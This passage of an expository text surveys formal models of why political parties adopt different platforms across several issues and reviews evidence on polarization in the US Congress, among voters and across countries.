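If the platforms differ, at least one candidate always has a reason to move. A candidate who is sure to win can move slightly towards her ideal and still win. If the candidates are tied, one who prefers her own platform to her rival's can move slightly towards the rival's and win outright, and one who prefers the rival's platform can copy it.

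In the example, both parties can settle at (3, 6), which is C's ideal point. C votes against any change, so a new platform needs both A's and B's votes to win, and every position closer to both of them is lower on the second issue. Either party would lose more on that issue than it could gain on the first, so neither moves. This equilibrium remains after small changes in the parties' ideal points. Office-motivated parties would have no equilibrium with these voters.

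The agreement between the parties does therefore keep them away from the centre, as the popular argument implies, but it moves them there together.

Different platforms can be stable if one party stands at its own ideal and its rival cannot do better by winning. For example, if the parties' ideals are (3, 8) and (3, 10) and each stands at its own, the party at (3, 8) wins, and its rival has no winning platform that it prefers to (3, 8). This is the two-issue version of a single-issue contest between parties that lean the same way. This stability requires both ideals to line up exactly with C's. If the losing party's ideal is (2.9, 10) instead, it can find a platform close to (3, 8) that it prefers and that A and C will vote for.

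### Why a third issue upsets the agreement

The shared platform at (3, 6) is no longer stable if there is a third issue on which the parties differ. Suppose all three voters and the left party want 0 on this issue and the right party wants 1. The shared platform becomes (3, 6, 0). The right party can now offer (3, 5.98, 0.2), which makes a small concession on the second issue and moves slightly towards its own ideal on the third. A and B are each 6.69 from the new platform instead of 6.71, so the right party wins. It is also better off, because the new platform is 6.39 from its ideal instead of 6.40. Voters who already have what they want on an issue lose very little from a small change, so the party can make up for it with a small concession on another issue.

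Duggan and Fey show that this problem is general. With three or more issues, the parties can share a platform in equilibrium only if each voter outside the plane containing that platform and the two parties' ideals has a counterpart who wants to move in exactly the opposite direction. This is nearly as demanding as Plott's pairing condition. With an even number of voters, no such equilibrium exists on any number of issues, unless both parties want to move in the same direction from the shared platform.

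If the parties care even slightly about holding office, the agreement at (3, 6) also breaks down, because either party can move to (3, 5.99), win with the votes of A and B, and lose almost nothing on policy. When holding office has any fixed value and the number of voters is odd, the parties can share a stable platform only at a median in all directions.

When parties care about policy, uncertainty about voters can keep them apart on several issues, as it does on one. But Duggan and Fey prove that if there is no equilibrium when parties can predict voters perfectly, there is still none when voters are only slightly unpredictable. Policy goals can therefore explain a lasting gap on several issues only if there is also a fair amount of uncertainty.

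### Power as insurance

Parties can also choose different platforms when they want only power. Bonomi (2026), in *Divide and Diverge*, studies two identical parties with no policy goals and no loyal voters. After they choose platforms, a scandal or economic news makes one party more popular with everybody. Votes then determine how much power each party gets, including legislative seats, appointments and influence over the agenda.

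Bonomi assumes that power has diminishing returns. A party gives its first positions to its most valuable members and allies, so the tenth post is worth less than the first. Half of the power is therefore worth more than half as much as all of it. If the platforms are identical, every voter reacts to the news in the same way, and one party takes all the power. By offering different platforms, the parties give some voters a reason to stay with them when the news is bad.

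Suppose half the voters are at 0 and half at 100, and that a party values half of the power at 0.7 of the value of all of it. Voters' dissatisfaction with a platform grows with the square of its distance from them, reaching 1 at the far end of the scale. A group's chance of supporting a party rises by 25 percentage points for each unit by which it is less dissatisfied with that party's platform than with the other's. If both parties stand at 50, each has an even chance of winning both groups, which is worth 0.50.

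If the left party moves to 30, its chance of winning the left group rises to 54 per cent and its chance of winning the right group falls to 44 per cent. On average it wins slightly fewer votes, but it now has a 10 per cent chance of winning only the left group, so its expected value is 0.44 + 0.10 × 0.7, or 0.51.

The equilibrium follows from the value of each group. A party gains 0.7 from its first group and only 0.3 from adding the other, so it chooses a platform that gives its own group a weight of 0.7. In general, if half of the power is worth $v$, and the groups are at $L$ and $R$, Bonomi derives the platforms

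$$x_{\text{left}} = vL+(1-v)R, \qquad x_{\text{right}} = (1-v)L+vR.$$

Here the parties stand at 30 and 70. Each wins everything with probability 0.4, nothing with probability 0.4, and its own group alone with probability 0.2, so each has an expected payoff of 0.54. The parties stay apart only because power has diminishing returns. With constant returns, $v$ would be 0.5 and both parties would return to 50.

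A party in this model may gain when voters who dislike it become more hostile. If the left group moves from 0 to −20, the parties move to 16 and 64. The right party's chance of winning the left group falls from 40 to 36 per cent, but its expected value rises from 0.54 to 0.56. The left party has followed the left group further left, which makes the right group more loyal to the right party. Most of the votes the right party loses would have come in landslide wins, when it needed them least.

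### Which disagreement the parties adopt

With several issues, the parties in Bonomi's model still never share a platform, but they also have to choose what to disagree about. They do best to disagree along the line that divides voters most clearly into two camps. If the distribution of voters is elliptical, as it is when opinions follow a bell curve, this is the line along which opinions vary most, called the first principal component. The distance between the parties is proportional to the standard deviation of opinion along this line.

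Suppose opinions on two issues have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\varrho$. The standard deviation along the line of greatest disagreement is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+|\varrho|}.$$

If the issues are unrelated, this is $\sigma$, and the parties are as far apart as they would be on one of the issues alone. They are 22 per cent further apart if the correlation is 0.5, and 34 per cent if it is 0.8. As in the satisficing and valence models, a new issue separates the parties further if it divides people in the same way as the old one. An unrelated issue adds to the gap only if it is more divisive than the old one, in which case it becomes the main line of conflict.

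Bonomi compared this prediction with the 2024 American National Election Study, using respondents' positions on seven issues, including government spending, abortion and defence. The line along which their opinions varied most captured 58.5 per cent of the variation. It was only 3 degrees from the line joining the average positions that respondents assigned to Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

This fits the model, but any theory in which parties stand for different groups of voters, or in which voters adopt their party's opinions, would also put the candidates on roughly that line. People may also have placed candidates according to their feelings about them, so Bonomi treats the result as descriptive. The survey does not test the assumption that power has diminishing returns.

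The motive for insurance depends on institutions. If winning a majority brings almost all the power, a loyal minority is worth little, and both parties move to the median voter when one group of voters is clearly pivotal. Bonomi argues that even presidential systems leave the losing side with seats, staff and allied organisations. The gap between the parties also shrinks, and eventually disappears, as voters' choices depend more on personal reactions than on news that moves everybody together.

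The model avoids the cycles in the instability theorems partly by assumption. Bonomi proves that an equilibrium exists with several issues if the electorate is symmetrical around a central point, which also gives it a median in all directions. There can be several equilibria, and Bonomi concentrates on those both parties prefer, where the parties are furthest apart.

### Safe seats

A party that competes in many districts may choose a different platform from its rival's to make elections cheaper. *Party platforms in electoral competition with heterogeneous constituencies* (Eyster and Kittsteiner, 2007) models two parties that first choose national platforms on a single issue. Each party's local candidates can then move from its platform toward their district's median voter, but moving further costs more. Each party weighs the total seats its candidates win against the total money they spend.

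Suppose both parties' platforms are at 50 and a district's median voter is at 80. Neither candidate starts closer to that voter, so they compete by moving right, and both bear the burden of moving although only one can win. If the right party's platform is at 65 instead, its candidate starts closer and can win by moving less. The party loses some districts in the middle, which were hard to fight anyway, and gains safe ones on the right. The left party has the same reason to move left.

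The logic resembles that of the shopkeepers who move apart to avoid a price war. It depends on candidates being able to change position, but only by spending money. If campaigning is cheap enough for candidates to adopt the local median everywhere, the parties return to the middle of the range of districts to minimize their candidates' total spending. Osborne's parties, which cared about winning a majority of districts, also met at the median of the district medians. The parties therefore separate because they care how much they spend to win, and this can happen even with only one issue.

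### Candidates who want what is best for everyone

In *Why the Political World is Flat*, McMurray (2019) drops the assumption that voters have different interests. All voters want the policy that is best for society, but they have different information about what it is. For example, some think government spending would end a recession, and others think it would be wasted. The two candidates also want the best policy but have no private information, so each has to consider what her own victory would reveal about which policy is best.

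A candidate's platform matters only if she wins, and she is most likely to win if voters' information points towards her side. In a very large electorate, the majority is almost certain to choose the candidate closer to the best policy. The candidate on the right therefore reasons that if she wins, the best policy is somewhere on the right, so she adopts the average of all the possible best policies there. Her opponent does the same on the left.

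McMurray represents the possible policies on two issues as a disc with a radius of 1. If the best policy is equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, the average position in one half of it is $4/(3\pi)$, or 0.42, from the centre. The candidates thus stand 0.85 apart, although they want the same thing and began with the same beliefs. They have policy goals and do not know which way the voters will lean, which also separates parties when there is only one issue. McMurray earlier found a similar separation in that case, even when candidates were strongly motivated to win.

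If the two issues are unrelated, the candidates can separate in any direction. One might be to the right of the other on both spending and interest rates, or to the right on spending and to the left on interest rates. But the truth about one issue often bears on the truth about another. Government spending and lower interest rates will both help in a recession if the economy works roughly as Keynesian economists believe, and both may be useless if it does not.

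McMurray shows that any such link, however weak, leaves only two possible lines of conflict, one where each candidate's positions logically belong together and one where they do not. The second line is unstable. Suppose voters begin to choose mainly on spending. If the candidate who favours spending wins, her victory is evidence that spending works, and therefore that lower interest rates work too. She adopts both policies, voters respond to her new platform, and the process continues until the candidates are on the first line.

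The correlation between the issues also affects how far apart the parties are. In one of McMurray's examples, the correlation between the best policies on the two issues can be as high as 0.4. At that level, each candidate in a large election stands 0.53 from the centre on the stable line and 0.32 from it on the unstable one, compared with 0.42 when the issues are unrelated. The more extreme pair of platforms is also better for voters, because the election reveals more about which policy is right.

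McMurray's model gives a reason why the same opinions might go together in different countries, since a logical connection between opinions does not depend on local parties. It is less plausible as an explanation of why candidates take firm positions before an election, because its candidates learn about policy by imagining that they have won and have no advisers or convictions of their own. The model also explains less about disputes in which people know the facts but want different things.

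### Three parties on a line

A third party can keep the first two apart even if nobody's aims change. Eyster and Kittsteiner describe a 1984 model by Thomas Palfrey in which two established candidates know that a third will enter, so they move apart to leave the newcomer no advantageous position. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the established candidates are at 25 and 75, a newcomer cannot get more than a quarter of the vote anywhere.

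Three parties that can all keep moving have no equilibrium on such a line. If the party furthest to the left or right stands alone, it gains votes by moving towards its neighbour, so in an equilibrium each of these two parties must share its position with another. With only three parties, all of them would have to be in the same place. Each would then get a third of the vote, and any of them could get about half by moving slightly to one side.

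When voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, four parties can settle in pairs at 25 and 75, each with a quarter of the vote. According to Mellacher, Osborne argued in 1993 that the standard model generally has no equilibrium with several parties.

### Rings of parties

Campbell and Ackland simulated parties on one and two issues, using a method that physicists apply to moving particles. Each party repeatedly tries a small random change of position. It keeps changes that win votes and sometimes keeps one that loses votes, which represents mistakes and gambles. In the two-issue version, each issue runs from −1 to 1, so the possible positions form a square. Campbell and Ackland measured polarization as the parties' average distance from the centre, rather than the gap between them.

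The table gives their results for voters who are spread evenly and always support the nearest party. The figures for one issue and for two may not use the same scale, so it is safer to compare numbers within a column.

| Parties | One issue, parties may pass each other | One issue, parties may not pass | Two issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
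| 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Two parties stay next to the centre whether there is one issue or two, and random moves account for the small distances that remain. Adding a third party makes the biggest difference, while the differences from adding more are small and some are within the simulations' margin of error.

With two issues and a single-peaked electorate, three parties form a rough triangle around the centre. Larger numbers of parties form a ring, which grows as more join, and with 20 parties there is a second ring. Each party on the ring appeals to a wedge of voters that widens towards the edge. Its average supporter is usually more extreme than the party, because moving inwards wins votes from its rivals.

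Two parties meet in the middle of the electorate whose two clusters disappear when each issue is taken separately, because the clusters are mirror images, which makes the centre a median in all directions. For opinion to have one peak on each issue but two overall, each cluster must be between about 0.71 and 1 standard deviation from the centre on each issue. Campbell and Ackland's example figures put the clusters only 0.3 standard deviations from the centre, which would produce just one peak, so their simulations presumably used tighter clusters.

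With more parties, the hidden division reappears. Four parties split two and two between the clusters, five split two and three, and six split three and three. Ackland concludes in *Politics and Elections* that two-party governments are more representative than multi-party ones. If two parties in the same cluster form a coalition, its policy differs from the position that most people favour on both issues.

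That conclusion depends on which parties govern together. A coalition of one party from each cluster might agree on a policy near the centre. The simulations also cover only party positions, not the bargaining after an election.

### Activists and corners

Parties do not treat all supporters alike. Campbell and Ackland assume that people with extreme opinions are more likely to campaign, give money or stand as candidates, so they have more influence than their single vote. In the model, the vote that a party tries to maximise is

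$$V=\int W(x)\,\frac{|x|^{2\alpha}}{(1+d^2)^{\tau}}\,dx.$$

Here $W(x)$ is the number of voters at position $x$, $|x|$ is their distance from the centre and $d$ is their distance from the party. The integral covers everyone closer to this party than to any other. A higher $\tau$ makes distant voters more likely to stay home, and a higher $\alpha$ gives people far from the centre more influence. With $\alpha=1.5$, someone at a distance of 1 from the centre has eight times as much influence as someone at 0.5. With $\tau=1.5$, a voter at a distance of 1 from the nearest party has a 35 per cent chance of voting.

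At those settings, four parties settle near the four corners of the square and almost never change places. A party that moved inwards would lose the voters and activists near its corner and find few influential people in the middle to replace them. Two or three parties also go to the corners when both effects are present and at least one is strong.

The corners exist because the model uses a square space. A square lets people be extreme on both issues at once, so the corners are further from the centre than the edges are, and people there have the most influence. A round space would have no favoured directions, and nothing would hold the parties to particular combinations of views.

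In this model, activists and abstention together moved the parties further from the centre than the sum of their separate effects. When everyone votes, giving extremists extra weight should not separate two parties in a symmetrical electorate, because the weighted electorate is also symmetrical and its centre is still a median in all directions. When voters can abstain, a party that returns to the centre loses some of its most influential supporters, who stop voting rather than switch to its rival.

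The cross-country correlation of −0.22 between turnout and polarization does not test the effect of activists. It is only just significant at the 5 per cent level (p ≈ 0.045), and the polarization index combines four types of polarization, so it does not directly measure the distance between platforms. Campbell and Ackland also cite Sara Hobolt and Julian Hoerner, who argue that polarization raises turnout because citizens have more at stake. If both effects operate, they would partly cancel out in a comparison of national averages, and the weak correlation could hide a stronger influence in either direction.

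## How far apart real parties stand, and on how many issues

The US Congress has the longest record of where two competing parties have stood, because it has kept its members' votes since 1789. Political scientists turn those votes into positions with DW-NOMINATE, a method Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. Yang and colleagues used these scores to test the satisficing model. Voteview's *About the project*, by the team that publishes the scores, compares the result to a road map.

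### Turning votes into positions

Suppose four legislators take part in three votes. A opposes the other three in the first, A and B oppose C and D in the second, and D opposes the other three in the third. Only the order A, B, C, D or its mirror image lets each vote divide the line at a single point. If A and D later vote together against B and C, no order fits all four votes. A researcher can count the last vote as an error or add a second axis on which A and D are close together.

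DW-NOMINATE applies this idea to millions of individual votes and allows for chance. It gives each motion two positions, $y$ for the policy if the motion passes and $z$ for the policy if it fails. On one axis, a legislator at $x$ votes for the motion with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\beta\left[e^{-w^2(x-y)^2/2}-e^{-w^2(x-z)^2/2}\right]\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ gives 50 per cent when the bracket is zero and approaches 100 per cent as the bracket grows. $\beta$ measures how strongly policy, as opposed to chance, guides votes, and $w$ is the weight of the axis. Both curves have the same bell shape as the satisfaction function in the satisficing model. A computer then searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most likely. Scores on the first axis run from −1 for the most liberal legislators to 1 for the most conservative.

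Randomness in voting helps the method estimate distances. Legislators near a motion's dividing point vote less predictably than those far from it, so occasional defections help to locate them. Strict party discipline removes this information. If A and B always voted against C and D, their votes would fit both two parties at opposite ends of the scale and two parties just either side of the middle. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) reports that the method recovers the order of legislators, but party polarization is a distance, which is harder to recover.

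### What the scores cannot show

The scores don't include voters, so they can't show how far either party is from the median voter. They also cover only the votes that took place, and party leaders largely decide what comes to a vote. The political scientist Saunders points out in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes* that leaders avoid votes on trade, immigration and war powers, issues that could split their own parties. Kisaalita (2020) found in *Pick Your Poison* that certain kinds of votes can substantially change legislators' estimated positions.

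The choice of votes used to score a politician can matter a lot, as the case of the congressman Ron Paul shows. Krasa and Polborn (2014), in *Policy Divergence and Voter Polarization in a Structural Model of Elections*, note that his score was more conservative than those of 99 per cent of Republican members of Congress. Yet he attracted fairly moderate voters when he ran for president, because of his views on foreign policy questions that the House rarely votes on.

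The method also makes an error when members at a party's extreme vote against their own party. If a left-wing Democrat rejects a Democratic bill because it does too little, she votes with the Republicans, and the method counts her vote as conservative. Voteview examined this problem for four left-wing Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had cast votes to which the method assigned a low probability.

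Legislators also vote against proposals in order to deny the other side a victory. Saunders cites Frances Lee's argument that this has become more common because either party could win control of Congress at almost any election. A score built from votes cannot separate this tactic from real disagreement.

The scores are relative, so comparing 1971 with 2025 requires a given score to mean the same thing in both years. The method helps by letting members change position only smoothly during their careers. According to Saunders, scholars doubt precise comparisons between 2025 and the 1890s but do not dispute the direction or steepness of the change over the last fifty years.

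### The gap in Congress

Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2022) gives the parties' average scores in the House of Representatives for 1971–72 and 2021–22. *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* (2026), an example paper for a data analysis course, calculates these averages from Voteview's data for the Congress that began in 2025.

| Congress | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
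|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2021–22 | −0.38 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 2025–26 | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The gap has grown by about 60 per cent since 1971–72, and the Republicans' move accounts for nearly four fifths of the increase. CNS Maryland's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025) also puts the Senate gap at over 0.9. The parties were far apart in the nineteenth century too, with a gap of 0.79 in the House and 0.75 in the Senate in 1879, according to Lewis's *Polarization in Congress* (2026). They then moved closer for much of the twentieth century, so any explanation of the gap has to account for its fall as well as its rise.

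Democrats and Republicans in Congress no longer overlap ideologically. Pew Research Center found that in 1971–72, 144 House Republicans were to the left of the most conservative House Democrat, and 52 House Democrats were to the right of the most liberal House Republican. The overlap ended in the House in 2002 and in the Senate in 2004. This measure is sensitive to outliers, because a single unusually conservative Democrat can place dozens of Republicans in the overlap.

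*How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* makes a sturdier comparison, between the Democrat who is more conservative than 90% of House Democrats and the Republican who is more liberal than 90% of House Republicans. The gap between them was 0.11 in the 1960s, 0.35 in the 1990s and 0.55 in the 2020s. So even in the 1960s, the parties overlapped mainly at their edges.

Much of the change came from the South. In 1971–72, Southerners made up 31 per cent of House Democrats and had an average score of −0.14, compared with −0.39 for other Democrats. By 2021–22 both groups averaged −0.38. Democrats outside the South had hardly moved, so the party's average shifted because its Southern members became fewer and more liberal. Republicans moved right both in the South and elsewhere. Southerners rose from under 15 to about 42 per cent of House Republicans, and their average score went from 0.29 to 0.57,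 while the average for other Republicans reached 0.46.

Saunders reports Sean Theriault's estimate that perhaps a third of modern polarization comes from sitting members changing their positions, and the rest from new members replacing old ones. The satisficing model instead treats a party as a single point that moves towards more votes. It may still describe the result, but the parties in Congress have moved largely because their members were replaced.

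The parties' voting has become even more divided than their scores suggest. In 2025, 85.3 per cent of votes in Congress were *party-unity votes*, in which most Democrats oppose most Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026). The previous record was 74.6 per cent, in 2023. But the Senate often votes twice on a nomination, once to end debate and once to confirm, and both votes count. Of the 577 party-unity votes that Senate Republicans won, 338 concerned nominations.

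### One Congress, many elections

The median voter theorem applies to one contest at a time, so a gap between the parties in Congress does not by itself refute it. If every House candidate took the position of the median voter in her district, Democrats would still win mostly in liberal districts and Republicans in conservative ones, and the parties' average positions would differ.

Districts have become more one-sided. Saunders reports that the median House Democrat's district leans 13 points Democratic and the median House Republican's leans 13 points Republican, a difference of 26 points, up from 15 in 1997. Some of the growth in the gap between the parties in the House may therefore reflect where voters live and how legislatures draw the districts.

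Senators from the same state allow a cleaner comparison, and Pennsylvania has one from each party. In 2025 the Democrat, John Fetterman, broke with his party more often than any other Democratic senator, but still on fewer than one in five party-unity votes. His Republican colleague broke with his party on at most 11.8 per cent of them, the rate of the Republican who did so third most often. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least about two thirds of party-unity votes, which shows some divergence within a single electorate.

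### Whether voters have moved apart

*Polarization lost* (2022) notes that scholars all agree that Congress has polarized but disagree about whether ordinary citizens have. The political scientists Morris Fiorina and Samuel Abrams argue that Americans' opinions have stayed mostly moderate and that the politicians moved first. Alan Abramowitz argues that voters have polarized too, a case he made with Saunders in "Is Polarization a Myth?".

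Part of the dispute is about definitions. Venegeroles notes that some researchers look for a wider spread of opinion, while others look for two separate peaks and find most people still near the centre. Voters can also divide more sharply between the parties without changing their minds, which researchers call *sorting*. For example, suppose an electorate has 50 liberals and 50 conservatives, and 30 liberals and 20 conservatives vote Democratic. If 45 liberals and 5 conservatives do so a generation later, the parties' supporters differ much more than before, but the electorate's opinions have not changed.

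Krasa and Polborn tried to jointly measure voters' opinions and the distance between presidential candidates. If two candidates offered the same policies, a person's opinions about abortion or trade unions would not help predict their vote, which would depend on the candidates' personal appeal. The better such opinions predict votes, the further apart the candidates must be. Krasa and Polborn applied this idea to the American National Election Studies for the ten presidential elections from 1972 to 2008, using six questions on cultural matters and three on economic ones.

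They estimate that the candidates were closest in 1976. By the 2000s the distance on cultural issues was about four times as large, while the distance on economic issues was never more than about 50 per cent larger than in 1976. The method shows how each distance changed, but not which was larger in any one year. It also assumes that candidates' personal appeal mattered equally to voters throughout. If voters had come to care less about it, their opinions would have predicted their votes better, and the candidates would seem to have moved apart even if they had not.

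Voters changed differently. The table shows the spread of their opinions, as a standard deviation on scales from 0 to 1, and the share of votes that those opinions would predict correctly in a tied election.

| | 1976 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of cultural opinions | 0.139 | 0.140 |
| Spread of economic opinions | 0.168 | 0.183 |
| Correlation between cultural and economic conservatism | 0.18 | 0.46 |
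| Votes predicted correctly | about 68% | about 79% |

Krasa and Polborn then paired the voters of one election with the candidates of the next to isolate the effect of sorting, and attributed the remaining change to shifts in voters' opinions. Between 1976 and 1996 these shifts contributed almost nothing overall. They contributed more in the next three elections, mainly because cultural and economic opinions became more closely linked.

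These estimates support Fiorina and Abrams up to 1996 and give Abramowitz a stronger case afterwards. They also count against Downs's explanation that parties separate when voters form two distant camps, because the candidates moved apart while the spread of opinion on each set of issues barely changed. The candidates' much larger shift on cultural issues fits Kamada and Kojima's suggestion that parties diverge where voters regard all distant positions as about equally bad. But that suggestion does not explain why the candidates were so close in 1976, unless voters' tastes later changed or fewer voters later held middle positions.

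### Many issues on few axes

Congress votes on hundreds of questions a year, but a single liberal–conservative axis explains most of how its members vote. In 2005–06, it alone accounted for about 93 per cent of members' choices in votes that were not unanimous. A second axis adds only about 1 to 6 percentage points. It mattered most when an issue such as slavery or civil rights divided the parties internally, and Poole dated its decline to about 2000. Saunders thinks the second axis has collapsed in the votes but perhaps not in members' opinions, since leaders keep divisive questions from coming to a vote.

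Voters may disagree along more axes than their representatives. The number of axes depends on how voters' opinions on different issues are correlated. Suppose the issues are taxes and immigration, and every voter is either liberal or conservative on each. If a quarter of voters hold each of the four combinations, knowing a person's view on taxes doesn't help predict their view on immigration, so we need two axes to describe voters' opinions.

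Now suppose that 40 per cent are liberal on both issues, 40 per cent are conservative on both, and 10 per cent hold each of the mixed combinations. Each issue still divides the electorate in half, but the correlation between them is 0.6. If liberal counts as −1 and conservative as 1, the variance is 1.6 along the line from liberal on both to conservative on both and 0.4 at right angles to it, so one axis captures 80 per cent of the disagreement.

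One way to count the effective dimension is to add the variances along the axes, square the total, and divide by the sum of their squares. Here this gives

$$\frac{(1.6+0.4)^2}{1.6^2+0.4^2}\approx 1.5.$$

The four equal groups give exactly 2 dimensions. If everyone were consistently liberal or consistently conservative, there would be 1. Ten issues with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair would count as only 2.4 dimensions. By this measure, the economic and cultural opinions in Krasa and Polborn's surveys went from 1.9 dimensions in 1976 to 1.65 in 2008.

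Other researchers have found similar trends with different methods. Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman concluded in 2008 that the link between Americans' opinions and their party was strengthening faster than the links among the opinions themselves. Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy later found that the links between opinions on different issues had strengthened since 2004. Daniel DellaPosta, using more than four decades of surveys, described a growing range of opinions joining the same clusters.

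Recent surveys suggest that one axis is still too few. In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), Americans' self-placement on a liberal–conservative scale explained over 61 per cent of the variance in their average agreement with liberal or conservative policies. But someone who is very liberal on half the issues and very conservative on the other half has the same average as someone who is moderate on all of them.

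*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people judge AI systems' answers to political questions, also asked respondents for their views on 20 issues. Conservative answers on one issue tended to go with conservative answers on the others. But the second axis of disagreement accounted for almost as much of the variation in answers as the first. Each person answered only four of the questions, so the survey gives a rough picture of how views on all 20 issues are related.

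In several of the models, stronger correlations should push the parties apart. In the satisficing model with a tolerance of 0.6, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.46 increases each party's distance from the centre by more than a third, from 0.29 to 0.40. In Bonomi's model the same change widens the gap between the parties by only 11 per cent. Over roughly similar periods, the House gap grew by about 60 per cent and the presidential candidates' cultural gap grew about fourfold. So even if a loss of dimensions does push parties apart, the effect in these two models is too small to explain all of the observed widening.

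### Economic and social distance

*The Changing Polarization of Party Ideologies* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2023) uses both axes of the congressional scores from 1865 to 2021, calling the first economic and the second social or cultural. When the parties moved apart on one axis, they usually moved closer on the other (the two distances have a correlation of −0.86). Between 1920 and 1960, for example, the economic gap shrank while Democrats became more socially conservative than Republicans. Both trends reversed after the mid-1960s.

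In their explanation, voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a disc, and each person takes part in the primary of the party whose expected platform is closer. This divides the disc in half, and if its radius is 1, the average ideal point in each party is 0.42 from the centre. A random swing in the parties' popularity means that neither is sure to win the national election, but a more moderate platform has a better chance, so each primary chooses one between its party's average and the centre.

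The platforms then lie in the directions that voters expected, so the expectations confirm themselves. This works for any direction. The parties can be at opposite ends of any line through the centre, but always at the same distance from it, as in the two-issue simulation of the satisficing model. With the total distance set to its historical average, 0.79, the gaps satisfy

$$(\text{economic gap})^2+(\text{social gap})^2=0.79^2.$$

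If the parties agree on social issues, they are 0.79 apart on economic ones. If they are 0.5 apart on social issues, the economic gap falls to 0.61. Disagreeing on a second issue therefore changes what the parties disagree about without increasing the overall distance between them. They separate because each serves its own members and neither knows who will win, and they could separate for the same reasons if there were only one issue.

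Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model follows the historical gaps closely, but they made the test easier by using the actual ratio of the social gap to the economic gap for each Congress. The model supplies only the overall distance, which they assume is constant. The model's economic gap cannot exceed 0.79, whereas the House's is now 0.91, and Chatterjee and Eyigungor acknowledge that the model does not explain the rise since 2000.

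A more basic problem is that the second axis captures only the divisions that the first does not. Krasa and Polborn found that presidential candidates moved much further apart on cultural issues after 1976, while Chatterjee and Eyigungor's social gap shrank over the same decades. Both can be right, because a cultural dispute that divides the parties in the same way as taxes counts towards the first axis and leaves the second looking empty. Votes on race, for example, came to follow the usual liberal–conservative line as Southern Republicans replaced Southern Democrats. The negative correlation may partly reflect this reclassification instead of a trade-off between two kinds of disagreement.

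The model also assumes that voters' opinions are spread the same way in every direction and never change. Krasa and Polborn's surveys suggest otherwise, because cultural and economic opinions became more closely linked.

### Countries with more parties

Americans' social and economic opinions are unusually closely correlated. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries since 2013. In 96 countries they could compare social opinions, such as views on abortion and immigrants, with economic ones, such as views on redistribution. The median correlation across these countries was 0.01. Among Americans the correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.48 among Canadians, 0.37 among the Dutch and 0.18 among Swedes. In Hungary it was −0.16, so economic conservatives there were slightly more liberal on social issues.

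By the same count, the American figure gives an effective dimension of about 1.5, while the typical country's is almost exactly 2. In Campbell and Ackland's simulations of electorates of that kind, more than three parties spread into a ring around the centre. A single left–right scale would misplace many of those parties.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found ten countries where social and economic opinions were clearly correlated. In those countries the correlation was 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics and 0.28 among the most interested third. Parties that depend on activists may therefore face more one-sided demands than the whole electorate would make. This fits theories in which activists pull parties away from the centre, although the surveys do not show whether parties responded to activists' demands.

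In the same study, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether parties divide mainly over the issue that most divides their voters, as Bonomi's model predicts. They compared five areas of opinion: social liberalism, economic policy, commitment to democracy, hostility to elites, and the role of religion in government. They measured the parties' positions with expert ratings, giving larger parties more weight. The main division among the parties matched the main division among the public in 45 per cent of 121 countries, about twice the 22 per cent expected by chance.

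The parties' main division matched the public's much more often when the public was most divided over social liberalism than when it was most divided over economic policy. Social liberalism divided the public most in 47 countries, and it also divided the parties most in 27 of them. Economic policy divided the public most in 23 countries, but it divided the parties most in only 3 of them. Across countries, parties tended to be more divided on social liberalism where the public was more divided on it (a correlation of 0.34), but on economic policy they tended to be less divided where the public was more divided (−0.34). Bonomi's prediction therefore holds better for social questions than for economic ones, at least when it is extended from two parties to many.

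Some of the mismatches may come from the surveys. Two survey programmes covering the same country identified the same main division only 41 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Others come from loyalties that none of the five areas measures. In Lebanon, whether people are Sunni or Shia predicts almost perfectly which party they feel closest to, but it explains less than 1 per cent of the differences in their commitment to democracy.

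## Whether voters reward moderate candidates

Parties may stay apart because moving to the centre would win them no extra votes, as in the satisficing model when voters' tolerance is low. Or moving to the centre may win votes, but the parties want something else more. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by comparing how moderate and extreme candidates perform, mostly in elections to the US House of Representatives.

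Comparing the vote totals of moderate and extreme candidates is not enough to show whether voters reward moderation, because parties tend to nominate moderates where they are weak and more committed partisans where they are strong. Extremists could therefore win more votes on average even if they lose some because of their views.

### Extremists who barely win a primary

The political scientist Andrew Hall got around this problem by studying close primaries. When a moderate and an extremist split the primary vote almost evenly, chance largely decides who wins. Districts where the extremist narrowly won should therefore resemble those where the extremist narrowly lost, so any difference in their general election results should come from the nominee.

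Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, studied House elections from 1980 to 2010, using candidates' donors to judge how extreme they were. Nominating the extremist instead of a more moderate candidate reduced the party's vote share by 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. These effects almost disappeared in districts that were safe for the party. In competitive districts, the other party won so often after an extremist's nomination that the next representative was, on average, further from the extremist's views than if the party had nominated the moderate.

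Hall and Daniel Thompson used the same method in 2018 for primaries from 2006 to 2014. They concluded that extremists lost mainly because they raised turnout among the other party's supporters more than among their own. This would have counted against models in which a party moves outwards to keep its supporters voting. But Hall and Thompson (2025), in *Revising ‘Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?’*, withdrew the finding after the political scientist Adam Bonica spotted a flaw. The extremists had been running in harder districts. Where the extremist had narrowly won the primary, the party's previous presidential candidate had done 6 to 12 points worse than where the moderate had.

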